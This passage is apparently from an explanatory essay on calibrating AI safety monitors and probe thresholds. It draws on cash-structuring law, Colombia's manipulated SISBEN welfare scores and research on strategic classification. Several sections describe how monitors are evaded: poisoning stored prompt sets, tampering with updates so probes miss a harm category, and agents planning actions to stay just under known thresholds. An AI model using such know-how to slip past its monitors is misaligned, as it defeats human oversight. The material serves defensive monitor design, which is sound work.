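A developer can also give each calibration an expiry date. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) found that safety classifiers could perform much worse when their numerical inputs drifted by only 1% to 2%, and recommended retraining them for every new version of a model. A sensible rule would make a threshold expire when the model, its instructions or the usual task length changes. It should also expire after a fixed time, because attackers can change their methods even if the model isn't updated. Expiry limits how long a bad threshold stays in use, but renewing the threshold still requires new labeled cases.

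A rolling baseline compares current behavior with a recent period, such as the past month, instead of the period before launch. Amazon Web Services' undated *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends weekly windows for agents that developers are still changing and monthly or longer ones for stable agents. The company warns that a baseline frozen at launch will eventually flag every day as abnormal. Staff soon learn to ignore such constant alarms.

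But a rolling baseline can miss a slow increase in harm, because the baseline rises too. Suppose harmful actions increase by 5% a month, and the alarm sounds when a month's count is more than 20% above the previous month's. It will never sound, even though harmful actions more than triple in two years. With a fixed baseline, it would sound in the fourth month.

A threshold that always flags the same share of recent traffic has the same weakness. A monitor that flags the top 1% of 100,000 conversations flags 1,000 of them. It could catch every harmful conversation if there are 100, but if there are 2,000, it must miss at least half. The review team's workload would be the same in both cases.

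Shire and Kim measured this effect by using live traffic to reset thresholds after model updates. They kept the share of flagged prompts constant while the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5%. The probes then caught only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts, compared with 35% to 72% when the researchers used stored harmless prompts instead. When 25% of prompts were harmful, detection fell to between 4% and 7%.

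Stored prompts avoid this problem only if attackers can't alter them. When Shire and Kim added ten high-scoring harmful prompts to a set of 1,000, the probes caught less than 2% of attacks. The threshold was set to flag the top 1% of the set, or ten prompts. The harmful prompts had the ten highest scores, so the threshold rose above the score of every harmless prompt. Stored prompts also become outdated as ordinary users find new uses for the system, so reviewers have to add recent harmless cases from time to time.

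The safest arrangement uses a rolling baseline to detect sudden changes and a fixed one to detect slow changes, with a person deciding when to move the fixed one. The developer also needs a private set of labeled attacks to measure detection. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who tampers with a model update so that the probe overlooks one category of harm. In three of five attempts on one category, both the AUROC check and an estimate of the false positive rate missed the damage. Testing the probe on a secret set of 47 to 99 attacks per category revealed the damage every time. However, the researchers designed this test after seeing the attack, and it can protect only the categories it includes.

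## The $10,000 cash report and Colombia's welfare score: limits that people know

Traffic also changes because people learn where a limit is and adjust to it. Manapat didn't think fraudsters' reactions could explain most of Stripe's decline, and many of Bing's advertisers were slow to react to new reserves. But when a limit is public and people gain a lot by staying on one side of it, their reactions can distort the records enough to mislead anyone who uses them.

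### Reporting cash above $10,000

American banks must file a report with the Treasury whenever a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. Investigators use these reports to look for drug trafficking, fraud and terrorist financing. Some customers avoid the report by splitting a large sum into smaller deposits, a practice called structuring.

Congress made structuring a crime in 1986, punishable by up to five years in prison. It is a crime even if the customer earned the money honestly, as long as the purpose was to avoid the report. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors also had to prove that the customer knew structuring was illegal, and Congress removed that requirement the same year.

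A shop that deposits its $9,000 in takings every evening breaks no law, but its records can look the same as those of someone who is structuring, which means splitting up cash deposits to avoid the $10,000 report. The Internal Revenue Service used to seize money from small businesses largely because of such patterns. In 2019 Congress limited these seizures to money that came from an illegal source or that someone had structured to hide another crime.

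The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs for Congress. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement had used only a small portion of the reports. Banks and other businesses now file about 62% more of them than in 2002, probably in part because of inflation. The Treasury set the $10,000 limit in 1972 and has never adjusted it. GAO calculates that the equivalent in 2023 would have been about $72,880, so inflation has made the limit much stricter without anyone deciding that it should be.

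The general limit was still $10,000 in September 2026. A bill in the 2025–26 U.S. Congress, H.R. 1799, would raise it to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. The director of FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, told lawmakers that senior Treasury officials were discussing the thresholds, according to the trade news service MLex.

FinCEN has instead lowered the limit near the Mexican border for money services businesses, such as check cashers and money transfer shops. In March 2025 it ordered these businesses in 30 ZIP codes to report cash transactions above $200. Six months later it raised the threshold to $1,000, which *FinCEN Expands Southwest Border GTO, Raises Reporting Threshold* attributes to concern about the burden on legitimate businesses. The latest order covers parts of eight counties in Texas and New Mexico until March 1, 2027, according to Orrick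 InfoBytes' *FinCEN reissues geographic targeting order for money services businesses along southwest border* (2026).

### How banks tune alerts they don't publish

Banks also run software that looks for suspicious patterns, and they keep its thresholds secret. When the software flags an account, an investigator decides whether the bank should report it. To tune a threshold, banks commonly have investigators review one sample of past cases just above it and one just below.

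Suppose a bank's software raises an alert when an account receives more than $20,000 in cash within 30 days. Investigators review 200 accounts that received between $20,000 and $25,000 and find 20 suspicious ones. They then review 200 that received between $15,000 and $20,000 and find two. The bank would probably keep the threshold, but if investigators had found 15 in the second group, the bank would probably lower it.

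This is better than relying on old alerts alone, because it provides labels for cases the current rule let through. But two cases in 200 give only an imprecise estimate. If 4,000 accounts fall in the lower band, anywhere from about 5 to 140 of them could be suspicious.

A larger sample would narrow that range, but it would still contain only accounts near the threshold. A money launderer who knows roughly where the threshold is and keeps to $8,000 a month won't appear in either sample. If many launderers do this, both samples will contain fewer suspicious accounts, and the bank may conclude that it can safely raise the threshold.

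The labels are also only investigators' opinions. Banks seldom learn whether a report led to a conviction, and an account that looks ordinary at one bank may be part of a scheme that involves several banks.

### Colombia's poverty score

In the 1990s, Colombia began using a poverty score called SISBEN to decide who could receive welfare benefits. Officials interviewed families about their housing, utilities, education, household members and income, and a computer program turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or below qualified for subsidized health insurance. The national government supplied the questionnaire and the software, but each municipality chose when to hold the interviews and processed the answers itself.

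In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) examined the records of about 18 million people in poorer urban neighborhoods, whom officials interviewed between 1994 and 2003. The records included every family's answers as well as its score, so the researchers could recalculate the scores.

At first, many people thought an interview was enough to qualify. The number of interviews rose before local elections, most sharply in 1997, probably because mayors hoped to win votes. Some time after July 1997, the national government explained the scoring formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998 on, the number of people at each score dropped abruptly just above 47, and the drop grew larger until 2003.

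Most of the recorded scores matched the answers, so few officials had typed in a lower score, and someone had changed the answers instead. In one municipality, the records show interviews with about 45,000 people in different neighborhoods on a single day. All of them have a score of 31, the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data entry person.

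Camacho and Conover searched for similar cases by looking for families interviewed in the same municipality and month who gave almost identical answers. They found about 415,000 people with highly suspicious records. Of these, 97% scored below the limit, compared with about half of the people in a 1993 national household survey. Most of those with suspicious records (91%) had been interviewed after 1997.

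They estimate that around three million people, in a country of about 40 million, had their scores changed. That is about a third of the number who should have qualified, and the cost was about 7% of the health and social security budget. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, so the three million figure is much less certain than the drop at 47. Some of those people may also have been poor enough to deserve help despite their original scores.

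The break was larger where the previous mayoral election had been close, but only in interviews from the six months before an election. This supports the view that local politicians were responsible for much of the manipulation, although some families probably lied as well. An organization that sets a limit for its AI systems could face the same problem if it judges its teams by how often their systems exceed the limit, because the people who enter the data would have a reason to change it.

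### What a break can reveal

A family's score depends on about two dozen answers, so without manipulation nearly as many families should score just above 47 as just below it. Suppose 1,800 families score within one point of 47, with 1,000 below and 800 above. If each family were equally likely to fall on either side, there would be about 900 on each, give or take 42, so a gap this large would almost never arise by chance.

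Even without cheating, high scores may be more or less common than low ones, so statisticians fit a separate curve to the scores on each side of the limit and compare the two curves there. They also have to rule out other causes of a break. The Colombian formula allows about 16 billion combinations of answers, and Camacho and Conover checked that these don't naturally produce a break at 47. They also applied the formula to household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which people had no reason to cheat, and found no break. Colombia's 1999 recession could have lowered many scores, but it wouldn't have lowered them to exactly 47.

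The test is useful for AI monitors because it needs no labels. A developer can compare scores from a trial in which the monitor only records actions with scores after enforcement begins. If the monitor blocks everything that scores 50 or more, and actions start to pile up at 48 and 49, someone or something is probably adapting to the threshold.

Adaptation can also be what the developer wants. An agent that responds to a refusal by choosing a safer command will also produce lower scores. Reviewers have to read some of the actions just below the limit to tell which kind of adaptation has occurred.

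A smooth distribution doesn't prove that nobody has adapted. The 45,000 people with a score of 31 are among the clearest evidence of manipulation in the Colombian records, but they don't contribute to the break at 47.

A break also invalidates a common way of measuring a program's effects, which compares people just below a limit with people just above it. The method assumes the two groups are alike apart from the program. Once officials move some families below 47, perhaps those with political connections, the groups differ in other ways. A developer who compared actions just above and just below a monitor's threshold would have the same problem.

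### Moving the limit in advance

If the institution can predict how people will react, it can allow for this when it sets the limit. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) analyzes this as a game between an institution and the people it judges. The institution publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Each person then decides whether to change the features the rule uses, which takes money or effort. The institution wants its decisions to be correct for people's original features, and each person wants to be accepted with as little money or effort as possible.

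Suppose that being on the allowed side of a limit is worth b to a person and that changing a score by one point costs c. Changing the score is worthwhile if the total cost is less than b, so everyone on the wrong side within b/c points of the limit will do it. For example, if a monitor blocks every action that scores 50 or more, b is $100 and c is $20, people will disguise any action that would otherwise score between 50 and 55.

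The institution can respond by moving the limit b/c points, in this case from 50 to 45:

| Original score | With a limit of 50 | With a limit of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Allowed | Allowed |
| 47 | Allowed | Allowed after a change costing about $40 |
| 53 | Allowed after a change costing about $60 | Blocked, because a change would cost about $160 |
| 58 | Blocked | Blocked |

The new limit stops everything that originally scored 50 or more. But people whose harmless actions score between 45 and 50 now have to lower their scores to do what the old limit allowed. Those who don't know how, or don't see why they should, are blocked. If 3% of a million harmless actions fall in this range, the change affects 30,000 of them.

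The calculation also depends on knowing b and c. If a change really costs $5 a point, people will move up to 20 points and a limit of 45 will stop few of them. If the cost varies from person to person, no single limit is right for everyone. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for finding a nearly optimal rule when the cost is the difference between the values of the old and new positions. They also prove that, for costs in general, no efficient method can always come close to the best rule unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely.

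The researchers tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It was more accurate than a standard classifier even when spammers adapted only a little and the assumed costs were partly wrong. This is encouraging, since nobody will know the costs exactly, but the researchers simulated the adaptation instead of observing it in real spammers.

Their examples also suggest that developers should look for signals that are hard to fake. The number of books in a home predicts a child's success at school, but if a school used it for admissions, parents could easily buy books that no one reads. A link to a malicious website is a better signal of spam, because a spammer who removes it defeats the purpose of the message. Similarly, a monitor that checks which files an agent deleted is harder to fool than one that reads the agent's description of its work.

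### When recalibration never settles

Developers who don't know the costs may plan to recalibrate the limit whenever behavior changes. This can fail even if they eventually learn about every harmful action. Suppose the harmful actions in the example originally have scores spread evenly between 50 and 60. Each month, the developer chooses the highest whole-number limit that would have caught every harmful action in the previous month's log. People then adapt to the new limit:

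| Month | Limit | Misses predicted by the backtest | Actual misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 49 | 0% | 40% |
| 3 | 48 | 0% | 30% |
| 4 | 47 | 0% | 20% |
| 5 | 46 | 0% | 10% |
| 6 | 45 | 0% | 0% |
| 7 | 50 | 0% | 50% |

In the first month, people disguise half of the harmful actions so that they score just under 50. The developer sees these in the log and lowers the limit to 49, but people then get their actions to score just under 49. When the limit reaches 45, disguising harmful actions is no longer worthwhile, so they keep their original scores. That month's log contains no harmful actions between 45 and 50, so the limit looks needlessly strict. The developer raises it to 50, and people start disguising harmful actions again.

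Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of such feedback. They treat the data as a function of the rule in force. The correct measure of a rule is its average loss on the data that appear when people respond to that rule, but recalibration uses the data produced by the previous one:

next rule = the rule with the lowest average loss on the data produced by the current rule

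A rule is stable if recalibration returns the same rule, but some problems have no stable rule. In one of their examples, the outcome is always 0 if the forecast is at least one half and always 1 otherwise, like a warning that prevents the harm it predicts. Recalibration then switches between forecasts of 0 and 1 forever.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated recalibration settles on a single stable rule under three conditions. First, the loss must be smooth, meaning that its slope changes at a rate of at most β. Second, it must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward with a curvature of at least γ. Third, the data must not shift too much when the rule changes. If ε is the most the data can shift per unit of change in the rule, then ε must be less than γ/β.

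Each round of recalibration then multiplies the distance from the stable rule by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is 0.4, a limit that starts 30 points away will be at most 12 points away after one round, 4.8 after two and 1.9 after three. If any of the conditions fails, recalibration may never settle. The theorem doesn't cover the monthly example because the loss there counts missed actions, so it jumps instead of changing smoothly when the limit passes an action's score.

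A stable rule isn't necessarily a good one. Perdomo and colleagues show that every stable rule is close to the best rule when people react weakly, if the loss also changes only gradually as the data change. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the only stable rule is the worst possible rule. In that example, recalibration steadily approaches the worst rule when ε is between half of γ/β and γ/β. A developer would see the limit stop moving and could easily conclude that it was correct.

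A random mixture of rules can be stable even when no single rule is. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a recent result by Farina and Perdomo that certain learning methods produce nearly stable mixtures no matter how people react. Again, stability does not indicate how much harm the mixture lets through.

### Agents that know the monitoring rule

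Most software for monitoring agents is built on the assumption that agents won't deliberately adapt to it. Kaptein and colleagues, who proposed a budget for rule-breaking tasks, assume that agents don't plan their actions to stay under thresholds. They considered this reasonable for agents in early 2026, which they said had no lasting model of themselves across tasks and no incentive to get around the rules. But they call the assumption fragile, because an agent with long-term memory and access to its own scores might learn to plan this way. They suggest that a monitor could simulate an agent's next few steps before allowing the current one, but they haven't tested this.

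Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, ran simulated tasks with an adversary that knew exactly how the monitor worked and could see its current reading. Without a monitor, there were 12.00 security violations per 24 tasks on average. A rule designed to detect one particular rate of violations reduced this to 4.71, and a mixed rule that covered many possible rates reduced it to 3.81. The difference between the two rules was 0.90, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 1.35.

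A monitor can therefore be useful even when its rule is known. However, part of the drop in violations from 12.00 to 3.81 came from running fewer tasks. An alarm permanently stopped the system, so the average number of tasks it carried out fell from 24.00 to 12.21. Stopping each run halfway, with no monitor, would have cut violations to about six. Among the tasks that did run, the violation rate fell from 50% to about 31%, which is a real improvement but much smaller than the drop in total violations.

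Neither rule raised an alarm in 48 runs without attacks, so the false alarm rate is probably below about 6% per run. Even a 6% rate would be very disruptive in ordinary use if each false alarm ended a day's work. The experiment gave the adversary its harmful goal, so it doesn't measure how often an ordinary agent would try to exploit a limit.

### Secrecy, audits and cumulative limits

Colombia responded to the manipulation by introducing a new questionnaire in 2003 and keeping the new formula secret. Secrecy probably made it harder to choose answers to get a particular score, but Camacho and Conover cite a later study that found individuals manipulating the new system too. Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy is unreliable because details may leak and outsiders can often learn about a rule from its decisions.

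Secrecy also hurts honest people. A family that loses its health insurance because of a data entry error can't check the calculation, and a developer whose agent is blocked can't tell what to change. A reasonable compromise is to publish what the rule forbids and give reasons for each refusal, while keeping the exact cut-off and the test cases secret.

Colombia later began checking people's answers as well. Fundación Karisma, a Colombian digital rights organization, reports that the fourth version of SISBEN compares them with 34 public and private databases. This makes lying harder, which raises c. But honest families give up some privacy and may lose benefits if a database is wrong.

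Random audits make cheating riskier even when people know the limit. Suppose the institution checks 5% of cases and a cheater who is caught loses $1,000. The expected penalty is $50, so someone who would gain $100 by passing will spend at most $50 on a disguise. At $20 a point, they will move their score by at most 2.5 points, compared with five without audits. Random audits also provide labels from the whole range of scores, unlike the banks' samples.

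A 5% audit of a million cases, though, means 50,000 investigations, nearly all of honest people. If auditors wrongly accuse 1% of those they investigate, about 500 people will have to defend themselves. The penalty also has to matter to whoever receives it. A business may fear losing its account, but an attacker who can open a new one has little to lose, and an agent can't pay a fine. For them, audits measure harm but do little to deter it.

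Some evidence from Colombia suggests that outside scrutiny reduces cheating. The break at 47 was smaller in municipalities with more community organizations and higher newspaper circulation. But the differences were very small, and these municipalities may have had more honest governments for other reasons.

A cumulative limit counts many small actions together, so splitting a large action into smaller ones is less useful. The $10,000 rule already adds up cash transactions within a day. Extending it to a week would catch more structuring, but a shop that deposits $2,500 in cash every weekday would have to be reported every week, despite staying well under the daily limit. Claude Code's limit of 20 denials similarly affects long sessions more than short ones, even when the agent is doing harmless work.

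Developers can reduce this drawback by comparing the total with the amount of ordinary activity, or by letting old actions drop out of the count, as Codex does. But people can learn a cumulative limit too, and a count covers only activity the institution can link. A bank can't add up deposits made at other banks, and a developer who counts each session separately can't see harm spread over several. Linking sessions and accounts would close some of these gaps, but it would require keeping more records about everyone who uses the system.
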